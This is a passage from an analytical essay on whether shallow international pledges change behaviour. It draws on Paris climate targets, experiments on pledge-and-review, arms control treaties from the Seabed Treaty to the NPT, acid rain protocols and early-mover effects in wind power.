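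The ratchet can also reduce effort if other countries base their demands for a new target on what a government achieved. Suppose a government has pledged to limit emissions to 100 and could cheaply cut them to 90. If it expects pressure to accept 90 as its next limit, it may stop at 98. Under-pledging alone makes a government's record look better than its behaviour, but here the fear of a stricter target makes the behaviour worse. Nobody can impose a new target under the Paris Agreement, so the effect there depends on how much governments mind the pressure.

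### A laboratory test

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), 195 German students played a game in groups of five. Each player could keep or contribute to the group five chips worth 10 cents each and 15 chips worth €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each member 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20, which represented a climate catastrophe. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the probability of that loss by 2 percentage points, reaching zero at 100.

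Beyond the 50th chip, an expensive chip cost its owner €1 and returned an expected 45 cents to that player, but €2.25 to the group as a whole. A player who cared only about money would contribute nothing. If everyone did that, each would leave with €14.50, counting a starting fund of €19, compared with €24 if everyone contributed everything.

The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal was adopted. They then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, the players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

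Without a review, players proposed an average target of about 79 chips. When they knew a review would come before or after the contributions, they proposed about 13 more. Pledges also rose, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Contributions changed less. They rose most, by 19 per cent, when the review came at the end, but this increase fell just short of even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. If the increase was real, it lowered the average probability of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent.

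So the players did not promise less when they expected to be graded. With one exception, those who pledged little also gave little, and many who pledged a lot gave little too.

But the game left out most of the reasons to under-pledge. The players controlled their contributions exactly, so they needed no margin for bad luck. They faced no penalty for a poor grade, and because the game ended after one round, they didn't have to fear a stricter target next time.

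A government that cared about such grades might be cautious, because a player who wanted a good final grade would have done best to pledge little and contribute a lot. Before anyone had contributed, each extra chip pledged improved a player's grade by about a third of a point. In the final review, each extra chip pledged worsened the grade by 0.16 points if the player contributed no more, while each extra chip contributed improved it by about a third of a point.

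Players who pledged one chip more contributed about 0.3 chips more. This may be another selection effect, in which players who already meant to contribute more also pledged more, so it doesn't show that pledging made them contribute more.

### Bargaining over pledges

States may also make shallow pledges because of how they bargain. In *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2022) models a negotiation in which each country proposes only its own contribution, and then every country must approve the whole set. Any refusal delays the agreement.

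A country that knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate could make the smallest pledge they would accept. When it is unsure, a larger pledge lowers the risk that they will refuse. Each country therefore gives some weight to the others' benefits when it chooses its pledge, and it gives them more weight when the uncertainty is greater. It gives them less weight if the same events tend to make all the countries patient at once, presumably because a country whose pledge was refused would then mind the delay less itself.

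In the earlier pollution example, a self-interested government would cut 24 units, while the best cut for all the countries together was 40. If each country gains equally from the deal and gives the others' benefits a quarter of the weight it gives its own, it will pledge to cut 24 + 0.25 × 16 = 28 units. This pledge is 4 units deeper than self-interest alone would produce, but 12 units short of the best joint cut. Uncertainty makes pledges deeper here because the countries are unsure about one another's patience. In the 106.4 example, it made pledges looser because countries were unsure about their own emissions.

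*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018) uses this procedure in a larger model in which countries also decide whether to join. The model predicts that the more each country promises, the fewer join. Harstad describes Kyoto as "deep-but-narrow" and Paris as "broad-but-shallow". Forty countries that each cut 4 units beyond what self-interest requires achieve as much as ten that each cut 16, so shallow pledges need not make an agreement worse overall.

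The model fits the broad differences between Kyoto and Paris, but Harstad built it to explain them, so the fit is weak evidence for it. The model's approval stage is also stronger than the Paris review, in which no country or committee can now send back a weak pledge.

### What public criticism rewards

Criticism from other countries and campaigners is the main penalty for missing a Paris target. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KPBS (2023) that naming and shaming means checking whether countries act consistently with their pledges and calling out those that don't. If critics check only this, a government can avoid criticism by pledging less.

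Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked 2,884 American adults in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined Paris and pledged a 25 per cent cut in emissions. Respondents then read, at random, about different government actions, with or without criticism from other countries. The percentages who approved were:

| What the government did | Without criticism | With criticism |
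|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval of the government by 22 percentage points when it pledged a 25 per cent cut and made only a 5 per cent cut, but by only 3 points when it made the full cut. A government planning a 5 per cent cut might conclude that it should pledge 5 per cent. The experiment didn't test whether that would work, because every respondent read about the same 25 per cent pledge. Respondents may also have approved of the larger cut itself rather than the kept promise.

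In a follow-up experiment, the government accepted the criticism, apologised and promised to do more. The penalty for the 5 per cent cut then shrank from 22 points to 8. If governments can avoid most of the penalty this way, they have less reason to pledge cautiously.

Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on climate policy in their own country. Those who thought it most effective tended to come from democracies with ambitious, credible pledges. If fear of criticism were the main influence on pledges, these countries should have pledged the least. Strong public concern about the climate may outweigh that fear, because it makes a weak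 pledge politically damaging at home too. The survey recorded experts' expectations, though, and did not measure how criticism affects pledges.

### Bold pledges and missed ones

The same researchers, without Carlton, had also asked the experts how ambitious and how credible countries' pledges were. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that the experts thought governments were most likely to keep the boldest pledges. Europe ranked first for both ambition and credibility. The United States and Brazil ranked last for credibility and near the bottom for ambition.

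This fits poorly with the theory that governments achieve high compliance by promising little. The researchers found that countries with more stable governments were more likely to have bold and credible pledges, so the ability to carry out policy may matter more than caution. But the researchers attributed the high expected compliance of China and other non-democracies partly to their less ambitious pledges.

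The ratings are also out of date, because the experts answered in 2020, under the first Trump administration, as Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* The experts judged ambition by what a country could feasibly do, given its economic strength. Tørstad and Wiborg cite the same study as evidence of a trade-off between ambition and compliance when ambition is measured by the warming a pledge implies. Whether more ambitious pledges are more credible therefore depends partly on how ambition is measured.

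Under-pledging also can't explain why many G20 members have promised more than their current policies seem likely to deliver. In *The Ambition Trap*, Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues (2025) warn that policymakers may make ever larger pledges and then fail to carry them out. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) raises the possibility that social pressure itself leads countries to make promises they are unwilling or unable to keep.

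In the goodwill example, the same incentives could produce both cautious pledges and empty promises. Suppose the government expects to emit 100 units but pledges 80. It will almost certainly fail and lose 28.5 points, but it gains 20 for the tighter pledge, so its net loss is 8.5. With the cautious pledge of 106.4, it loses 6.4 points for looseness and, on average, another 2.9 from the one-in-ten risk of failure, a total of 9.3. The empty promise of 80 is therefore slightly better for the government. If the penalty for failing were 57 points, the government would lose 37 with the empty promise and only about 11 with the best cautious pledge.

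A pass-or-fail review also treats narrow and huge misses alike, so a government that expects to fail has no reason to keep its pledge realistic. In practice, governments would stop earning praise for bold pledges once people stopped believing them. But by this reasoning, weak penalties like those of the Paris Agreement encourage governments to over-promise, and strong ones encourage them to leave a safety margin in their pledges.

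### Ways to weaken the incentive

A government could state its forecast separately from its safety margin, for example by saying it expects 100 units and is 90 per cent sure of staying below 106.4. If the forecast is honest, emissions should come in below it about half the time. Five results in a row below the forecast would happen by luck only about 3 per cent of the time, so reviewers could reasonably suspect padding. But with one pledge every five years, collecting five results would take 25 years. The evidence for ranges is indirect. Tørstad and Wiborg suggest that some states with vague targets would pledge more if there were less ambiguity. A range can also add slack if a government can claim success by reaching only the easier end, as China could with its 2035 target.

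Reviewers could also score a pledge's ambition before they score delivery. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, such a review raised the groups' targets and pledges but had no statistically significant effect on contributions. In Tingley and Tomz's survey, foreign countries sometimes criticised the United States for doing too little even though it had kept its promise. This criticism lowered approval among Democrats from 88 to 79 per cent but made little difference to other voters. Criticising a shallow pledge may therefore sway only people who already want more action.

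Any score for ambition needs a baseline, and governments often write their own. Of 154 first-round Paris pledges that Tørstad and Wiborg classify by type, 78 set targets relative to business as usual. A government can make such a pledge look more ambitious than it is by exaggerating its projected emissions, as Türkiye may have done. Sellers of carbon offsets can inflate their baselines in a similar way.

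An outside baseline makes this harder, but the government usually knows more about its plans than the forecaster does. If the forecaster's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 units, a slack of 6.4 could easily be a forecasting error. A gap like the one in Türkiye's reference scenario is much harder to explain as a forecasting error.

The climate experts mostly wanted scientists and neutral organisations such as the UN to compare countries' efforts. Emily Carlton, who co-wrote the survey, told UC San Diego that such organisations are in no position to condemn governments because their job is to get governments to cooperate. She said campaign groups and the media can condemn them more effectively. UNEP already publishes projections that campaigners and journalists can use to challenge a government's own baseline.

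## Were some successful arms bans bans on weapons states did not want?

Climate analysts have to estimate what a government would have done without its pledge. For some arms treaties, historians can find part of the answer in declassified papers, where officials recorded what they were planning and what they thought they would lose under a ban. American officials were unusually frank in their papers on the Seabed Treaty of 1971.

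### Choosing the cheap ban

The Seabed Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a coastal strip twelve miles wide. In 1969 President Nixon said such an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. Officials had just listed the arguments for and against it in a study that Gerard Smith, head of the US arms control agency, sent to the White House (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*). One argument in favour was that the United States had "no present plans or programs" for putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, and doing so did not look worth the money. The ban would not affect missile submarines, and the United States could still use the coastal strip if the government changed its mind.

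The same study covers two other proposals, and together the three show how officials sorted bans by what the United States would have to give up. The United States had publicly supported a ban on all nuclear tests for more than a decade, but it now wanted to test a new anti-missile warhead and check that its newest missile warheads could survive a nearby nuclear explosion. Some officials still favoured keeping the public position. They argued that having American diplomats restate it quietly would probably not lead to negotiations, and that if it did, the technical questions about inspection would let the United States control the pace. The seabed was the most promising topic for early progress, and talks about it could relieve the pressure for a test ban.

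The third proposal was to stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. The United States had been offering this for over ten years, and by 1969 it had stopped making the uranium and nearly all of the plutonium. It had also offered to dismantle some weapons and give the material to civilian programmes. Officials noted that weapons already due for retirement would supply enough material if the two sides reached agreement within two years. A cutoff would therefore have required almost no change from the United States but a good deal from the Soviet Union, which was still producing and had always rejected the proposal.

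American commanders opposed even the seabed ban. Ware (1969) reported in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's main concern was "not a question of current programs" but the risk to possible future ones. The United States led in marine engineering and could reach the deep ocean more easily than the Soviet Union, so the Joint Chiefs did not want to give up the option. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* reported that the Joint Chiefs' own staff expected to lose the argument.

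The Soviet Union had proposed banning all military activity on the seabed. This would have immediately restricted the United States, which had more installations there than any other country. According to the Arms Control Association, American negotiators refused because they considered submarine systems vital to US defence. The final treaty left out the military uses that mattered and covered a weapon that, in American officials' judgement, neither superpower had much reason to deploy. The evidence about Soviet plans is thinner because it comes from the American side.

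### The SALT freeze

The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) also required little. It froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, but as Downs and colleagues point out, the United States was not building any and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles. They could also fit several warheads to each missile, which the United States had been planning to do since before the talks, so the freeze did not stop the number of warheads from growing.

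The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The treaty required each side to cut its launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985. Including the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, total nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw "a remarkable compatibility" between these limits and what both sides were projected to build.

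### Rainmaking and lasers

It is harder to say that states gave up nothing in the environmental-modification convention of 1977. It bans the hostile use of techniques such as rainmaking if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", as quoted in Weather Modification History's *The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) Weather Warfare Ban*. The United States had renounced such methods in July 1972. EBSCO's *United Nations Agreement on Military Use of the Weather Is Signed* (2023) maintains that nobody had a practical weather weapon in use or under development at the time.

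Yet the United States had tried to use the weather in the Vietnam War. Tests for Operation Popeye began in October 1966, according to Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war*. Science for Peace's *ENMOD = Convention Prohibiting Military Use Of Environmental Modification Techniques* (1982) describes a major rainmaking project over Laos from 1968 to 1972, meant to harass the North Vietnamese. The two accounts are compatible only if Popeye did not count as practical, and it is unclear how much extra rain it produced.

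The United States stopped its military rainmaking five years before it signed the convention. The convention looks like restraint when compared with US practice in 1971, but by 1977 it required nothing new. At most, it made it harder to go back, and it left smaller-scale rainmaking legal.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon that some armed forces wanted. A Chinese state company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical sights, which it cancelled that year. Both countries therefore had something to give up, but less than the protocol's name suggests, because it covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It allows range-finders, target designators and lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind people.

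### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and thought a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. They also worried that poorer countries could make them cheaply, so the United States had more to gain from keeping other countries from getting them than from having them itself.

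When governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons, so the depth of its commitment was close to zero. The Soviet Union signed the same text while it had an active programme, which the convention required it to close.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme instead of ending it. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but the convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter, and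 the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992.

For most of those twenty years, a researcher counting proven violations might have recorded two states keeping their word, when one was breaking a promise that required a great deal and the other had kept one that required almost nothing. An analyst can check compliance without knowing the baseline, but only if someone can see what the state is doing. That is hard with bacteria, because they need little space and many of the same laboratories could make vaccines.

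This case fits the argument that deep promises fail without enforcement. A state may also sign a deep commitment precisely because nobody can check it, a possibility that the simplest form of the argument leaves out. The convention may even have encouraged the Soviet programme, since a secret weapon is worth more when rivals have disarmed. But some Soviet officials appear to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, in which case they might have continued the programme with or without the convention.

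### Treaties that scrapped real weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, is the clearest early example of a treaty that limited weapons states were already building. It restricted the main navies' largest warships, and the United States cancelled eleven that were under construction. But it is unclear how many of these the United States would have finished without the treaty, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for them.

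Downs and colleagues call the Washington Naval Treaty both the most ambitious arms control treaty ever and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The US Navy pointed to a clause that allowed extra weight for protection. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than their governments had announced. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, including "naval base" and "fortification", but that cannot explain why governments published false weights.

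Their most dramatic example is the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired, which weakens the example. The treaty also restrained navies that broke it, since an overweight cruiser was a much smaller departure than a new fleet of battleships would have been. The signatories therefore resemble the earlier State B, which missed its target but still cut more than a state with an easy target.

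Later treaties removed weapons already in service. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 removed about 30 per cent of the long-range missiles and bombers it covered and 40 per cent of their warheads. A 1990 treaty made large cuts in tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe.

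Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep cooperation without enforcement, because the forecast of what the Soviet Union would have built describes "a political system that no longer exists". They compare using that forecast to measuring NATO's achievement by how much better Germany behaved after the Second World War than during it. The post-Soviet pollution figures raise the same problem.

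Their doubt applies more strongly to some treaties than to others. The two sides signed START five months before the Soviet Union dissolved and carried it out afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by mid-1996 Russia had gone from 10,271 strategic warheads at the end of the Soviet period to 8,586, while the United States had gone from 10,563 to 8,106. The American cut was larger, at 23 per cent against 16, so Russia's bankruptcy cannot be the whole explanation. But the United States had lost its main enemy, which also reduced the number of weapons it would have wanted without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar cuts. Governments willing to do that might also have reduced their long-range weapons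 without START, though perhaps less evenly and with no right to inspect each other's bases.

The INF Treaty is harder to explain as a ban on weapons that states did not want. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended, and the United States had begun deploying its missiles in Europe only in 1983. Soviet policy was already changing under Gorbachev, but nothing suggests that either side was about to scrap these missiles on its own. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

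Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in 2023. That figure overstates how much the convention changed what the United States did, since Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy its ageing stockpile. But the army had planned to replace part of that stockpile with newer weapons, which the convention ruled out. The United States and Russia complied imperfectly, both missing the final deadline of 2012 by years. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this treaty has inspectors, who could count declared stocks. However, international investigators found that Syria's forces had gone on using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013.

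### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain anyone?

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But most members probably never wanted nuclear weapons.

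The think tank's companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, separates three kinds of NPT member. Some had no interest in the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian nuclear technology. In others, a government with no nuclear ambitions joined and a later government regretted it. All three look the same in the data, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its interest. Of thirteen statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

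Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances. They then paired members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. CSIS reports that the estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If those risks stayed constant, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years, compared with about one in nine members.

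That is a large gap, but as in the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII, matching cannot rule out unrecorded differences, such as a weaker interest in the bomb among the countries that joined. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, though smaller ones could still exaggerate the effect. Few countries have tried to build a bomb, and historians disagree about when several programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a result.

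### Does it matter that nobody wanted the weapon yet?

The best reply to the claim that states gave up nothing by accepting these bans is that a state can't know what it will want in twenty years. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, argues that renouncing nuclear weapons is a sacrifice for every state, because nobody can predict how secure it will be. The Joint Chiefs made the same point about the seabed when they fought to keep an option they had no plans to use. Their opposition suggests that the option was worth something, though armed forces seldom volunteer to give up options.

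Supporters of the seabed ban relied on the same uncertainty. They thought agreement would be easier before anyone had deployed the weapons, and that a ban might discourage less advanced countries from placing crude nuclear devices on the seabed to blackmail their neighbours. No country is known to have done so. But missiles are easier to hide on submarines than on the seabed, so states may never have had a strong reason to break the treaty.

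Within about a year of the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms, which made biological weapons more promising than they had looked to Nixon's advisers. The Soviet programme took up the new methods, but the United States did not restart its own programme, even when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. The convention probably helped by making a return to the weapons illegal as well as embarrassing. But Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons might have held without it, since the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

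Changes of government provide another test. Iran joined the NPT under the Shah, and the revolutionaries who took power in 1979 inherited his promise and the inspections that came with it. After such a change, a treaty that required little restraint when the country signed it can require much more ten years later.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. For the United States this restated existing policy. Its 2022 review of nuclear strategy had promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use the weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

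China had not said this publicly before, so the statement gave other governments something new to hold it to. But China may not have given anything up. No public evidence shows it planned to let a computer order a launch, and its leaders have traditionally kept tight personal control of nuclear weapons. The statement also does not define human control or provide a way to verify it. Either country could use AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, leave a president a few minutes to approve it, and claim to have kept its word.

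Still, a state might one day want what the two presidents ruled out. In the last decade of the Cold War, Soviet engineers considered a system that would launch a retaliatory strike automatically if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The version the Soviet Union built left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

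## Can a pledge that is easily kept still change behaviour?

A pledge that requires nothing today may restrain a government that later wants what it gave up. Campaigners and officials can also cite the pledge in domestic debates, governments may find cheap options while preparing their reports, and public comparison may shame laggards into promising more. Countries that act early may make it cheaper for others to follow.

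Downs uses "transformationalists" for scholars who expect joining an agreement to change what a state wants. They recommend admitting nearly every state, starting with soft commitments, deciding by near-unanimity and negotiating with members that fall short. The Paris Agreement follows much of this advice. If the transformationalists are right, an agreement's early compliance record is weak evidence of its value, because most of the change comes later.

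### Making reversal harder

Suppose a country expects to emit 98 units and pledges 100, which leaves two units of slack. Five years later, a new government wants to reopen coal plants, which would raise emissions to 115. The unchanged pledge now has a depth of 15 units. If the government stays at 100 because of the pledge, the effect is a 15-unit reduction in emissions.

To test this, an analyst would compare governments that had come to dislike a commitment with similar governments that had never made one. Cases of the first kind seem to be rare. The United States made 10,189 treaties and other international agreements between 1789 and 1979. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of US foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt.

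Perhaps most commitments require only what governments don't mind doing. But officials may also drop an idea early because an agreement rules it out, leaving no dispute for historians to record. The best-known cases in climate policy are evidence against this effect. Canada left Kyoto when its target became inconvenient, and the United States left Paris. A pledge does little to prevent a reversal if a government can leave the agreement with few consequences.

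### Ministries, courts and domestic law

If pledges help people inside government, we would expect officials to defend a rule even when their ministers have lost interest in it. Chayes and Chayes quote Oran Young's remark that following rules is "a deeply ingrained norm among bureaucrats". They also cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who compared meetings in GATT's first decade to a reunion of the agreement's drafters. Those drafters would have been personally embarrassed to break rules they had helped write. A rule need not be demanding to have this effect, though the effect presumably fades as the drafters retire.

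Courts can help hold a state to its pledge only as far as domestic law allows. In 1972 a US federal appeals court held that Congress may denounce treaties and that the other branches cannot stop it.

In Europe, some loose international promises on air pollution did become Community law. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, finds that the European Community adopted its air pollution laws partly to meet its commitments under the acid-rain regime. He links two laws in particular to the regime. A 1984 law led to emission limits for new industrial plants, and a 1988 law set reduction targets for existing power stations and other large combustion plants.

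But the Community had relevant laws before the 1979 convention, and it later went further than the regime required. The European Commission was so dissatisfied with the targets in the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol that it did not sign. The EU joined in 2003, after it had adopted stricter national limits of its own.

Testing whether Paris pledges lead to new laws is harder because almost every country has made a pledge, which leaves few for comparison. An analyst could instead check whether countries that named a particular policy in their NDCs, such as a carbon price, adopted it more often than similar countries that did not name it. Even then, governments might name only the policies they already planned to adopt.

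### What governments learn from reporting

A government that must report its emissions needs people who can measure them, and those people may find low-cost cuts. If reporting works this way, later commitments should draw on the data and vary with the cost of each country's cuts and the harm its pollution does.

Polluting states refused to accept sulphur targets in 1979, so that year's acid-rain convention contained no numerical goals or deadlines. It did provide for research, consultation and the monitoring of pollutants and rainfall. Scientists and policymakers later worked together on computer models to find the cheapest way of protecting the areas that acid rain harmed most. They estimated each area's "critical load", the amount of pollution it could receive without significant harm.

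Governments used this work to negotiate the 1994 Oslo Protocol, which replaced the uniform 30 per cent cut with a separate target for each country. Germany promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 87 per cent and Greece by 4 per cent, as Patt notes in *Transboundary air pollution*.

Better information did not make governments willing to pay for full protection. They left out the most sensitive 5 per cent of each map square because protecting it would cost too much. They then agreed to close only 60 per cent of the gap between emissions and critical loads. Even an 87 per cent cut was not necessarily deep, since Finus and Tjøtta's simulation suggested that the Oslo targets were close to what governments would have chosen on their own.

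Downs doubts that members of an agreement learn much that outsiders don't, because campaigners and the media spread information across borders. But if the agreement produces that information, outsiders may benefit too, and comparing the two groups would miss that benefit.

### Public comparison

In 1984, Sweden and like-minded states, impatient with the talks on acid rain, promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The promise was not legally binding, but Byrne credits this "30% Club" with shaming uncooperative governments. A year later, negotiators wrote the same figure into the binding Helsinki Protocol. Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, calls this kind of pressure "tote-board diplomacy". A tote board displays running totals, for example at a racecourse or charity appeal, so that everyone can see who has put in how much.

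If public comparison works, the states that rank lowest should do more, whether or not they sign an agreement. Britain, Spain, Poland, Yugoslavia and the United States stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol. Yet Helm and Sprinz estimate that the regime led the western European non-members to cut about as much extra sulphur as the members did. Public pressure could explain this, but so could shared research. Byrne reports a more sceptical view among scholars, that members met the 30 per cent target mainly because heavy industry declined and energy policy changed for other reasons.

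The same approach failed with nitrogen oxides. In 1988, twelve states made a non-binding promise to cut these emissions by 30 per cent by 1998, and only three did so. Byrne suggests that governments may have felt less committed to this promise because it owed much to campaign groups, whereas the sulphur campaign had been led by Scandinavian governments, which wanted binding limits.

A less flattering explanation is that the western European members of the Helsinki Protocol were already on course to meet its target, which made it easier to shame others with it. Helm and Sprinz estimate that these states would have cut their sulphur emissions by more than 30 per cent anyway. The nitrogen promise was probably harder to keep, and most of the states that made it failed to keep it.

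Governments adopted the binding Sofia Protocol at the same meeting, and Isaksen's study suggests that its freeze on nitrogen emissions had an effect. The modest binding promise may therefore have achieved more than the ambitious non-binding one. Her estimate cannot fully separate the effects of the two promises, although Byrne thinks the non-binding one had little effect.

### Early movers

Hale (2018) gives the most developed version of the defence in *Catalytic cooperation*. He thinks scholars exaggerate how often states hold back because others might free-ride on their efforts. In his view, the main obstacle is often that a state has too little reason to act, and that can change as others act.

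In his model, a country's net gain from acting is:

gain = v × P(A) − c + b

Here *A* is the total action that all countries take, *P(A)* is the climate protection it produces, and *v* is how much this country values that protection. Acting costs the country *c* and brings it a private benefit *b*, such as cleaner air, a new industry or the votes of people who care about the climate. The usual model leaves out *b* and treats the other terms as fixed. Hale points out that they vary widely between countries, so some countries will act whatever the rest do. Their action then lowers *c* for the others, and may raise *b* and *v*.

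Suppose five countries are each deciding whether to switch to clean power, and each switch makes it $2 million cheaper for every country still waiting. The figures below are each country's costs minus all its benefits:

| Country | Net cost at the start | Net cost after the countries above have switched |
|---|---|---|
| First | −$1m | −$1m |
| Second | $1m | −$1m |
| Third | $3m | −$1m |
| Fourth | $5m | −$1m |
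| Fifth | $7m | −$1m |

At the start, only the first country gains by switching, but in the end all five switch. If each pledges just before it acts, every pledge is shallow and every country complies. But the pledges did not necessarily change what the countries did. If the first country would have switched without an agreement, the others would have followed anyway.

An agreement matters more if the chain of switches has a gap. Suppose the third country's cost starts at $5 million instead of $3 million. After two switches it would still lose $1 million by switching, so it waits, and the fourth and fifth wait too. If a pledge persuades the third country to accept that loss, the fourth and fifth will find it worthwhile to follow. One country's $1 million loss then leads to three switches, including its own. Hale adds that having many participants, including cities and companies, makes a gap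 less likely and an enthusiastic first mover more likely.

Wind power followed this pattern. In the 1980s California had more wind turbines than anywhere else, and Danish firms supplied them. Those firms interested their government in the technology, and it gave generous support, especially after the oil crisis. Germany overtook California in 1996, and its large market pushed costs down further. Chinese manufacturers later dominated production. Between 1970 and 2000, California, Denmark and Germany spent about $3.6 billion on wind research and subsidies, and the cost of wind power fell by 85 per cent. China and Texas were soon installing more of it than Europe or California.

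This is good evidence that countries that act early can lower costs for others. It is much weaker evidence that climate pledges change behaviour, because governments spent much of that money before any international climate treaty existed, and Denmark was partly responding to the price of oil. To credit an agreement, an analyst would have to show that it led some countries to act sooner or spend more.

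Hale also acknowledges limits to his argument. A corrupt government with large oil reserves may value climate protection so little that no realistic fall in costs would persuade it to act. If a problem improves only once total effort passes some threshold, a small country gains nothing from its own contribution to the common good until others have done enough. In the later journal version, Hale (2020) claims only that "important elements" of climate policy fit the model.

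Downs partly agrees. He thinks technology and prices change what states want more often than discussion does. Members of the Paris Commission, which regulated pollution in the North Sea and north-east Atlantic, banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies had developed water-based ones. The United States was the largest producer and user of CFCs in 1985, but it could push for the Montreal Protocol, and later for stricter limits, partly because chemical companies had developed substitutes. These gave DuPont and Allied Signal a reason to lobby for controls rather than against them. In both cases, the cheaper option came at least partly before the promise.

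### Did Paris lower projected warming?

Supporters of Paris often point out that the world is heading for less warming than when governments adopted the agreement in 2015. According to the research institute IIASA, which contributed to UNEP's 2025 report, projections of warming this century were then 3 to 3.5°C. The size of the fall since then depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Projected warming | Fall from 3–3.5°C |
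|---|---|---|
| Pledges, 2025 edition | 2.3–2.5°C | 0.5–1.2°C |
| Pledges, 2026 edition | 2.6–2.7°C | 0.3–0.9°C |
| Current policies, both editions | 2.8°C | 0.2–0.7°C |

Unlike the figure in the last row, those in the first two rows assume that governments will keep their promises. IIASA does not say which assumption its 2015 range uses, so at least one of these comparisons is between figures based on different assumptions. And although the forecasts have fallen, emissions rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024.

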